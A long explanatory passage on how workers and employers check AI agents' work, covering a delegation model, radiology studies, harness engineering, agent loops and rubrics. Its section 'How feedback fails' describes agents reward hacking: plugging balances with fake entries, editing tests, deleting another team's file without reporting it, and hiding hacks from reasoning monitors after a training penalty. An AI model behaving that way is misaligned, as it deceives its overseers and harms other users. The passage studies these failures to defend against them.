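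| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that the worker delegates the task | The worker chooses |
| s | Effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1 | The worker chooses |
| α | Verification reliability: how good the worker is at finding the agent's errors | Varies |
| β | Execution efficiency: how cheaply the worker does the task by hand | 0.5 |
| p | Agent's success rate | 0.65 |
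| w | Worker's success rate by hand | 0.75 |
| h | Hit rate: the share of the agent's errors that the check finds | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| M | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − β) = 2.5 |
| A | Cost of running the agent | 0 |
| V | Worker's cost of checking | s |
| b, l | Worker's gain from success and loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| B, L | Employer's gain from success and loss from failure | 14, 12 |
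| ξ | Share of the worker's costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |

The probability that the task ends in success is

Success = (1 − d)w + d[p + (1 − p)hw]

The first term covers work done by hand. A delegated task succeeds if the agent gets it right, or if the agent fails, the check finds the error and the worker's own attempt succeeds. The cost has the same structure:

Cost = (1 − d)M + d[A + V + (1 − p)hM]

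Utility, the measure of how well off each side is, combines the two:

Worker's utility = b × Success − l × (1 − Success) − Cost

Employer's utility = B × Success − L × (1 − Success) − ξ × Cost

Huang and colleagues chose their default values to make the model's effects visible, not to describe a real workplace. The results in the next table come from putting those values into the formulas with β set to 0.5, and do not appear in the paper.

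| Way of working | Checking effort | Agent's errors found | Success | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegated, α below 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegated, α = 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Delegated, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegated, α = 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Workers whose verification reliability is below about 0.18 delegate everything without checking any of it. This makes them better off, because they no longer spend 2.5 on each task, but their employer's utility falls from 6.75 to 4.9. Delegation benefits both the best checkers and their employers.

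The threshold of 0.18 is the α at which the benefit of a little checking equals the effort it takes. When the worker finds an error, redoing the task has a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8. That chance is worth 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for the redo. The agent fails 35% of the time, and the first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, so each unit of effort initially returns 0.35 × 8 × 2α, or 5.6α. Each unit also reduces the worker's payoff by 1, so checking isn't worthwhile when α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

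The employer has more to lose from a failure and bears only 30% of the effort, so it would want some checking at any α above about 0.02. But ordering weak checkers to try harder would not make delegation worthwhile. At an α of 0.1, even maximum effort would give the employer a utility of only 5.7, less than if the worker did the task by hand. Delegation benefits the employer only when α is above about 0.37.

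### Sudden switches and better agents

In this example, checking increases smoothly from zero as α rises above 0.18, but delegation changes suddenly because the worker's best choice is always to delegate every task or none. For any given level of checking, the worker's utility is linear in d, the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating a tenth of the tasks is better than delegating none, delegating all of them is better still.

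For someone who won't check, delegating saves M but lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, a loss of 0.1 × 14, or 1.4. The saving and the loss are equal when β is 0.72. A weak checker with a β of 0.73 does everything by hand, and the employer's utility is 7.1. One with a β of 0.71 delegates everything unchecked, and the employer's utility is 4.9. The two workers are almost equally skilled and almost equally well off, at 3.15 and 3.10, but the employer's utility is nearly a third lower with the second.

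A better agent can lead workers to delegate without checking, even when this leaves the employer worse off. Suppose a worker is quick by hand (β = 0.8) but bad at checking (α = 0.1). With an agent that succeeds 65% of the time, they work by hand, and the employer's utility is 7.2. With an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, they delegate without checking. Their own utility rises from 3.5 to 3.8, but the employer's falls to 6.2. This worker starts delegating when the agent's success rate reaches about 68%, but the employer benefits only above about 74%.

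Getting better at checking can do similar harm. A worker with the same β of 0.8 switches from manual work to checked delegation when α reaches about 0.35, and the employer's utility drops slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0. Utility recovers if the worker keeps improving.

The employer can change these choices by paying for checking directly. In the first example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the threshold for checking from 0.18 to 0.14. This requires the employer to observe real effort, which is hard when a careful reader and a bored one both leave a file open for ten minutes.

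### What the model assumes

The workers in the model know how often the agent succeeds and always act in their own interest. Every task is equally hard, every result is either right or wrong, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task from scratch. Huang and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time. In each case, some workers still delegated in a way that harmed the employer, although the number who did so changed.

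Two of these variations resemble ordinary office life. When workers believed the agent succeeded 70% of the time instead of 65%, more of them delegated harmfully. A tight time limit had a similar effect, because some workers who would have preferred to do the task by hand no longer had time, and the weak checkers among them delegated without checking. Another variation made delegation more awkward the more workers delegated. Some then delegated only part of their work, which made the switch more gradual.

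The researchers also fitted the model to one clinician who had read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The clinician did so in 15 cases with AI, and the AI alone did so in 14. Using the AI cut the average time per case from 173 seconds to 117. Differences of one to three cases are too small to confirm anything, and the researchers present this as an illustration of how to estimate the model's values. No one has yet tested whether real workers switch as suddenly as the model predicts.

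### When checking makes results less accurate

The model also leaves out false alarms, so in it a check can waste effort but can't damage a sound result. Real checkers do object to sound work, and including this possibility changes the conclusion.

Let f be the false alarm rate, and suppose that the person redoes everything they object to, succeeding with probability w. The check repairs a fault when the agent fails, the person notices and their own attempt succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − p)hw. It spoils a sound result when the agent succeeds, the person objects anyway and their own attempt fails, which happens with probability pf(1 − w). Checking raises accuracy only if

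(1 − p)hw > pf(1 − w)

Suppose the person finds half the faults (h = 0.5), objects to a tenth of the sound results (f = 0.1) and succeeds 75% of the time (w = 0.75). The table shows what would happen to 1,000 results.

| Agent's success rate | Faults repaired | Sound results spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 131 | 16 | +11.5 points |
| 90% | 38 | 23 | +1.5 points |
| 94% | 23 | 24 | −0.1 points |
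| 99% | 4 | 25 | −2.1 points |

Checking does more harm than good once the agent succeeds more than about 94% of the time. Below that rate, checking helps, but each error takes longer to avoid as the agent's success rate rises. If each check takes ten minutes, avoiding one error takes about an hour and a half of checking when the agent succeeds 65% of the time, and about 11 hours when it succeeds 90% of the time. These figures exclude time spent redoing work.

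The condition is easier to apply using odds. A success rate of 75% means odds of 3, or three successes for each failure. Checking helps if h/f is greater than the agent's odds divided by the person's odds. The person in the example is five times as likely to object to a faulty result as to a sound one and has odds of 3, so the check helps until the agent's odds reach 15, a success rate of about 94%. At the shop, 95% of the changes were sound, and the reviewer caught 60% of the faulty ones and objected to 10% of the sound ones. Her review improves the code only if her replacements are right more than 76% of the time.

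Several things can shift this threshold. Tasks the agent fails at are often hard for people too, so w may be lower for faulty results than for sound ones, which would make checking less useful. But many reviewers who object to a sound result will look again and keep it, losing time but not accuracy. An automated test with a false alarm rate of zero can't lower accuracy, because it never rejects sound work.

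The threshold is much lower for some yes-or-no decisions. If the person rejects the agent's "yes", the answer becomes "no", which is right exactly when the agent was wrong. Checking then helps only if (1 − p)h > pf. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate as before, checking hurts when the agent is right more than about 83% of the time.

### Do people improve on AI working alone?

Chess is an early example of people losing this kind of advantage. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For several years afterwards, according to the blog UX Tigers, the best chess came from a grandmaster and a computer playing together, a pair known as a centaur. Centaurs later lost that advantage, and the accuracy condition suggests why. As chess programs improved, a grandmaster who overruled one was increasingly likely to replace a good move with a worse one. But a chess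 program has complete information about the position and an exact definition of winning. The accountant's agent had no information about the card fee, so its success rate on her task is weak evidence of how good it is in general.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives average differences in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean the combination did better.

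| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

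People did better with AI's help, but they lowered the AI's accuracy when it was better at the task than they were. In one experiment, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so people must have overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. The same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs. People were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

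The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the cases in which AI was better alone are probably more common now. The experiments also rarely resembled work with agents. About 85% of the measurements concerned a choice from a fixed list of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided a task into parts and gave some to people and others to AI. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to be strong evidence. The analysis also left out any task that people or AI could not do alone, which excludes some of the best reasons for combining them.

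The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. In the ten papers that did include feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), compared with slightly worse in the other papers (−0.17), although the true value of either figure could be zero.

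The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The average was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, plausibly because an explanation makes any answer more convincing, and people learn which explanations to believe only by finding out which answers were wrong. But no study had randomly assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

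Combining separate answers avoids some of these problems. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors. If two doctors are each right 75% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time. Adding the doctors helps even though each is less accurate than the AI. However, it requires two complete human diagnoses, so it suits decisions in which an error has serious consequences.

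Agents have probably made the comparison less favourable to people since 2023, but there is little evidence from agents. In the data-science contest that Luo and colleagues ran in October 2025, the best teams of people using AI beat the agents working alone, but most teams did not.

### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's predictions when reading chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw the predictions, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in July 2023, and the AI dates from 2019, so the study tests people's behaviour more than current technology. It measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many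 of the conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved towards the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and worked about 4% more slowly. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when its predictions were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved the radiologists' accuracy, but they were bad at combining what they knew with the AI's predictions.

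Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight. They described a radiologist's final estimate with the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. (Here b and d are weights, unrelated to the symbols in the delegation model.) Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 and 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by six. The right answer is 60%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist would say about 32%.

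The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both were looking at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the same shadow leads the AI to predict a 30% chance of disease, the prediction may contain no new evidence. But 30% sounds alarming for a rare condition, so the radiologist becomes more suspicious. Giving the AI too little weight would, by itself, only have reduced its benefits. Counting the same evidence twice explains how its predictions could make a radiologist perform worse. A developer who reads an agent's explanation of its own code before judging the code could make the same mistake.

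The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. At a high enough cost, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly those where the AI was unsure, and in most of these they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their other information correctly, it would be worth having them decide with the AI's help in many more cases. Training might therefore change the best arrangement, but the study did not test any form of training.

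People working with AI got better results in a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and to help them find suspicious areas.

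| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (hit rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the hit rate was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. The radiologists with AI also had less reading to do. But the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologists made the results better or worse.

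The trial matched the standard results without a second human reading of every mammogram. Its success may be partly due to how it divided the work. The chest X-ray experiment only showed each radiologist an AI prediction, while the Swedish system also moved the second reader's time to the cases where the AI predicted it would be most useful. The trial tested both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The two studies also used different AI systems and looked for different diseases.

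### Keeping a check for accountability

Sometimes an organisation has to keep a person in charge whether or not this improves accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues mention legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation in radiology, where US-approved AI tools have typically supported a clinician's decision instead of making it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. In their data, people usually performed better with AI.

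Even where the law doesn't require a human check, someone may still need to answer for the result, as the accountant does when she signs the reconciliation. An employer can weigh the benefit of having someone answerable against the cost of the check and any loss of accuracy. Suppose agents approve the shop's refunds with 99% accuracy, and a person's check costs €2 in time and lowers accuracy to 97%. If each error costs €50, the extra errors add an average of €1 per refund, so the check costs the shop about €3 in total. The owner might pay that to have someone answer for a €5,000 refund to a business customer, but not for a €20 refund.

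The shop can avoid most of the lost accuracy by letting the reviewer stop a refund and ask for evidence, but requiring a second opinion before anyone changes the amount. In the formula, a review harms a sound result only when the reviewer replaces it with a worse one. The extra steps delay only the few refunds that the reviewer stops.

A check that doesn't help today may become useful if the agent gets worse. With the hit rate and false alarm rate from the earlier example, checking an agent that succeeds 97% of the time lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. If a new card processor or a faulty update cut the agent's success rate to 80%, the same check would raise accuracy by 5.5 points. The shop can notice such a drop without checking everything. In a random sample of 100 refunds, the reviewer would object to about 11 before the drop and 18 after it, which would be a reason to investigate.

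Accountability requires time to understand the work. If a company gave an accountant 300 reconciliations to sign each day, it could still blame her for the errors. But if an auditor asked in March why card fees had jumped in October, she couldn't answer without asking the AI agent.

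## Designing the feedback an agent works against

A person who checks an agent's work spends time on every result. An automatic check takes longer to set up but almost no human effort to run, and the agent can use it to correct its work before handing it over. Many developers have therefore shifted some of their time from instructing agents to building checks that show whether the agents did what was asked.

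### From an instruction to a check

The accountant told the agent to split card payments into sales and fees, to pair only amounts that match exactly, and to stop if the balances did not agree. The agent could misunderstand any of these instructions, and she would find out only by examining its results. To turn the instructions into a check, she first writes down small cases whose answers she already knows.

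| Ledger | Bank statement | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Card sale of €500 | €485 | Pair them and record a fee of €15 |
| Card sale of €500 | €480 | Leave both unpaired |
| Two cash deposits of €100 | One deposit of €100 | Pair one and leave the other |
| Cheque for €200 | Nothing | List the cheque as uncashed |

The agent's first script, which paired amounts within 5% of each other, would fail the first two cases by recording no fee in the first and wrongly pairing the amounts in the second. She should run the cases on that script to confirm this, because a test that passes both before and after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends this precaution for automatic checks in general.

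Next she needs a tolerance, because the card processor might round a fee up or down. Three per cent of an €18.50 sale is 55.5 cents, so a program that accepts only exactly 3% will reject correct payments. She allows each fee to be off by one cent. (The 5% rule allowed €25 on a €500 sale.) The program records the amount the processor kept, so the two closing balances must still agree to the cent.

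Under the stopping rule, the agent succeeds when all four cases pass and, on the month's real files, the fees and leftovers account for the whole difference between the balances. If it hasn't met both conditions after five attempts, it stops and reports that it failed.

Finally, she decides that the program should alert her when a card payment falls outside the tolerance, when a cheque is still uncashed after 60 days, and before anything changes in the ledger. The first alert would catch the discount that the sales director agreed over lunch. All this might take her an hour, which is worthwhile for a job that recurs every month but not for a chart she will use once.

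### A million lines without handwritten code

OpenAI tried this approach on a large scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and had the company's Codex agent write everything, including the tests and documentation. Engineers were not allowed to write any code by hand. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the agents through about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. That is roughly 2,300 lines per engineer per day, far more than anyone could read carefully, and the team made human review optional.

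Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to the agent's environment rather than the model. When Codex failed, the engineers asked which tool or rule it lacked and had Codex build it. For example, they let each agent start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser, and search its logs and performance measurements. An engineer could then ask the agent to make the product start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it did.

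Codex also copied patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it. As the codebase grew, they could not keep up, so they began turning their corrections into rules. They first updated the documentation in response to a review comment or bug report. If agents still made the mistake, the team wrote a program to enforce the rule. Other agents regularly searched the codebase for violations and proposed small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

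The same steps would work for the online shop's duplicated refund rule. A reviewer's comment on `refund_due` corrects one change, and a sentence in the documentation helps later agents if they read it. A linter, which is a program that searches code for forbidden patterns, can reject every change in which a file outside the refunds folder uses `order.paid_on`. It would have rejected the copied function, which reads that date. OpenAI's team put repair instructions in its linters' error messages, and the shop could likewise include an instruction to call `refunds.amount`. But the linter would also reject a harmless page that shows customers when they paid. Somebody has to decide whether preventing duplicates is worth such false alarms.

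Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells Codex, as Böckeler (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering*. She also objects that the rules protect the code's internal quality, while the account leaves out how the team verified the product's behaviour. This is a little harsh, because Lopopolo describes agents that reproduce a bug in the running product, fix it and record a video of the repaired version. But to do that, an agent needs information about what the product should do. Lopopolo mentions that engineers turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, but gives no examples.

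The team had also spent five months on its harness. Böckeler doubts that adding one to an old, inconsistent codebase would always be worth the effort. Lopopolo warns against assuming that other teams would get the same results without similar effort, and does not know how well the structure of the team's codebase will hold up over several years.

### Do instruction files help?

The team first tried a single large instruction file, AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. The file left less room for the task, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The engineers cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents, and added automatic checks that those documents are current.

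Research on instruction files for agents has produced mixed results. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that associated the files with shorter running times and less text written by the model, and another that found no improvement in task success and over 20% higher running costs. Both could be right, because reading the file costs money even if the agent then writes less. The file's contents probably matter too. Including the command that runs a project's tests can save the agent from searching for it, whereas advice to write clean code only gives it more to read.

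Instruction folders did raise pass rates in Li and colleagues' SkillsBench tests, but an agent reads those folders only when a task needs them, whereas it reads AGENTS.md for every task.

An agent can fail to follow even a good instruction file, but a linter can enforce the patterns it covers, as long as the agent isn't allowed to change the linter.

### Loops and the verification ladder

Once a check runs automatically, a person no longer has to start every attempt. A loop is a system that starts an agent, checks its result and starts it again until a stated condition is met. It repeats whole runs, in addition to the steps an agent already repeats within each run. In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) named the practice and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

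In one of Osmani's loops, an agent reads the previous day's failed builds and open problem reports each morning. For each problem worth fixing, a second agent drafts a repair and a third reviews it. Anything they can't handle goes to Osmani's inbox. A file records what they have tried, because the model retains nothing between runs.

Macedo divides the design of a loop into a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. The accountant already has most of these. She could use the arrival of the bank statement as the trigger and keep a list of uncashed cheques as the memory, so the program can calculate how long each has been outstanding. Macedo thinks a loop is justified only if the result of one run changes what the next one does, so a report that an agent prepares the same way every Monday needs only a schedule.

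How long a loop can safely run unattended depends largely on its check. Macedo ranks checks on a five-level ladder, which the table applies to the accountant's work.

| Level | Kind of check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program gives a definite yes or no | The balances agree to the cent |
| 2 | A program applies a rule to the output | Every leftover refers to an entry in the ledger or bank statement |
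| 3 | Events show later whether the result was right | A cheque listed as uncashed clears the following month |
| 4 | A model grades the result against a rubric | A model judges whether the explanations are clear |
| 5 | A person decides | The accountant approves the reconciliation |

Checks at the first two levels can run immediately and don't depend on anyone's opinion. They work best when they test the result rather than the agent's report of it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the AndroidWorld benchmark, in which an agent has to send a text message from a phone. The task counts as complete only when the phone's database contains the intended message.

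The ladder ranks checks by how objective and immediate they are, not by how much they cover. The first script's count of 412 pairs out of 415 was also exact, but it hid €600 of fees. The accountant, at level 5, caught a problem that no test covered.

Macedo also read and classified the 50 loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Half relied mainly on level 1 checks, 10 on level 2 checks, 11 on a model's judgement and one on a person's. Nearly three-quarters listed the ways the loop could end, such as success, lack of progress or an exhausted budget. But a person had to start 39 of the 50, and only 16 had a developed form of memory. The designers had apparently worked harder on recognising finished work than on running the loop without a person.

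These results come from one researcher's reading of one catalogue, and Macedo did not run the loops. People may also be more likely to publish a loop that has a clear test, so such tests may be less common in practice than in the catalogue.

### Are loops new, and do they help?

Few public software projects show signs of using agent loops. In August 2026, Lulla and colleagues searched a sample of 36,710 GitHub projects and confirmed them in 217, or about 0.6%. The true number is probably higher, because loops that run on a developer's own computer or use a tool's built-in scheduler leave no trace in the shared code.

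The figure could be lower, though, if it counted only projects where the agent repeats its work until a condition is met. In 180 of the 217 projects, events such as a new pull request usually started the agent, mostly to review the change. An agent that reviews each pull request once wouldn't meet that definition. The researchers used a model to help classify the 256 projects they inspected, and it recorded a goal or stopping condition in only 55.

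Lulla and colleagues also reviewed what practitioners had written about loops and found no systematic evidence of the claimed benefits. The writers relied mostly on anecdotes and their own figures. An engineer at the payments company Stripe, for example, said that its internal system produced about 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week, but that count doesn't show how many were worth having or how long people spent reviewing them. There were also reports of high costs, including a loop for repairing failed builds that used about eight million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in 48 hours. Lulla and colleagues have designed a controlled experiment on how goals and automatic checks affect results, but have not yet run it. The term was only about two months old when they searched GitHub, so we can't infer much from the lack of evidence about whether loops work.

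Some experienced engineers call a loop "a renamed cron job", after cron, the long-established program that runs commands at set times. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, reached a similar conclusion after collecting about 210 replies from practitioners. Most of their examples were scheduled or event-driven jobs with a more capable worker. One commenter replied that the worker makes the difference. An ordinary scheduled job does the same thing each time, but an agent may not, so it needs safeguards. If that is right, the new skill is designing the check rather than scheduling the job.

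Another objection is that the skill won't last. Max Kanat-Alexander, whom Lulla and colleagues quote from Orosz's newsletter, expects the tools to build in whatever developers now have to know about loops. This has already begun, as the makers of coding agents added commands between March and May 2026 that repeat a task or keep an agent working towards a goal. Few people now need to write the repeating script. The accountant would still have to supply the 3% fee and the one-cent tolerance, but a future tool might infer both from her old reconciliations, and she would only have to confirm them.

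### Work that has no exact test

Most deployed agents do not work against an exact test. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed agent builders between April and November 2025. Thirty-one survey respondents with agents in use or in trials explained how they evaluated them, and could name more than one method. About 74% had people check the output, 52% used a model as a judge, and 42% used rules. Three-quarters of those who used a model judge also had people check the output. In two of the interviewed teams, the model rated its confidence in each result, and experts reviewed the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest.

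Thirty-one answers, many from the researchers' own networks, can give only a rough idea of how common each method is, and they describe the systems of 2025. But the interviews suggest a reason for the pattern that may persist even as models improve. A coding agent can compile its program and run the tests straight away, whereas the mistakes of an agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval emerge later, as financial losses or delays for patients. In regulated fields, experts sometimes needed months to collect and label enough examples for a test.

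When work has no single right answer, people can grade it with a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. Suppose the accountant wants an agent to write a monthly memo explaining to the company's owner why the cash balance changed.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains every change of more than €1,000 | 4 |
| Gives amounts that match the ledger | 4 |
| Gives only causes that a document supports | 3 |
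| Fits on one page | 1 |

A memo with an invented reason for a fall in sales can still score 9 points out of 12, which is enough if the pass mark is 9. Whoever writes the rubric could give more points to the criterion that checks whether causes are supported, but it is safer to make that criterion a condition, so that a memo with an unsupported cause fails however good the rest is. It takes judgement to decide which faults other strengths can make up for.

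Different judges can check different parts of a rubric. Xu and colleagues point out that programs, people and models can all assess an agent's work against rules, rubrics or checklists. A program can count the memo's pages and compare its amounts with the ledger. A model can then assess whether the documents support the stated causes, and the accountant can focus on the cases where the model's judgment is uncertain.

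### How feedback fails

The simplest failure is an incomplete list of criteria, like the shop's test that left out earlier refunds. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a gap between the criteria and the real objective can steer such a system in the wrong direction. Loops carry the same risk, because the agent keeps changing its work until it passes the check, and anything the check ignores may get worse.

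Sometimes a check shows only that a program ran. Lulla and colleagues found that GitHub had marked some runs as successful although the agent had been skipped or had not done what was asked. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a system for sorting problem reports, but the agent had not started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing what it was meant to measure. The accountant requires the fees and leftovers to explain the whole difference between the balances. An agent that can't explain €600 of it could add a leftover called "other differences" for exactly €600. People do this too, and accountants call such an entry a plug. Her level 2 rule would block this leftover because it refers to no real entry. An agent could also edit her test cases, or write a program that recognises the four cases and returns the expected answers. She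 can guard against this by denying the agent permission to change the tests and keeping a few cases hidden from it.

How often agents do this depends heavily on the model. The safety firm Gray Swan tested for it by running 25 scenarios repeatedly on each model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the task in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to look for such behaviour, so the rates in ordinary work may be quite different. Still, a team might reduce its problems more by changing models than by rewriting its checks.

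Punishing the visible signs of reward hacking can backfire. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

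If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, and no released model came from it.

A loop could have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a team rejects every change whose description admits that the agent skipped a test. The agent can get its change accepted by running the test or by deleting the admission. The team would do better to have a program confirm that every test ran.

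Osmani considers a model far too lenient when it grades its own work. Macedo cites research in which a model's scores for its own work rose while the quality stalled or fell. Both recommend a separate checker, and Macedo adds that it should not share the first agent's context. Even an independent checker can make a mistake each time the loop runs.

Suppose an agent repeats a task until a judge accepts the result, and the judge accepts 90% of correct results and 10% of incorrect ones. If the attempts are independent, the quality of the accepted work depends mainly on how hard the task is for the agent.

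| Share of attempts that are sound | Average attempts until acceptance | Share of accepted results that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 3% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 31% |
| 5% | 7.1 | 68% |

If the agent can't do the task at all, the judge has a 41% chance of accepting a faulty result within five attempts and an 88% chance within 20, so a limit on attempts protects quality as well as the budget. When tasks vary in difficulty, a result that passed on the tenth attempt deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent sees why the judge rejected the last one. It may use that to correct the fault, or to produce a result that is still faulty but more likely to be accepted.

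### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a much better check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody had to read the whole proof, which would have been impossible, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier steps. A wrong argument therefore fails however persuasive it sounds. The Lean community ran several independent checks and certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

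People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but mathematicians have to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. The statement takes only a few lines, although it depends on definitions elsewhere in Lean's library. It is an exceptionally good specification because it defines success for 17 million lines of work so briefly, and the shop's website has nothing comparable.

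People had also chosen the problem. Alpöge guided the approach early on, until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean was of limited help with that early work because it can reject a wrong step but can't show whether an unfinished approach will work. We can't tell from one case how much of Alpöge's guidance was necessary, or whether a later model would need any.

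### Can agents write the checks themselves?

Writing the four cases took the accountant little technical skill, but it took most of the other skills needed to supervise an agent. She needed domain understanding to know that €485 is the right payment for a €500 sale and €480 is not. Deciding when the program should call her took judgement about which mistakes the company could tolerate. To think of the plug, she had to imagine how an agent might get round her check. Being able to read code would help too, because a test can pass without ever running, or by comparing a number with itself. Both faults are usually easier to find in a short test than in the program it is meant to check.

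Agents can already do much of the work of building these checks. At OpenAI, Codex wrote the tests and linters as well as the product. An agent could turn the accountant's table into working tests within minutes and suggest cases she had missed, such as a refund or a payment in dollars. It could also deliberately add bugs to the program to see whether the tests catch them.

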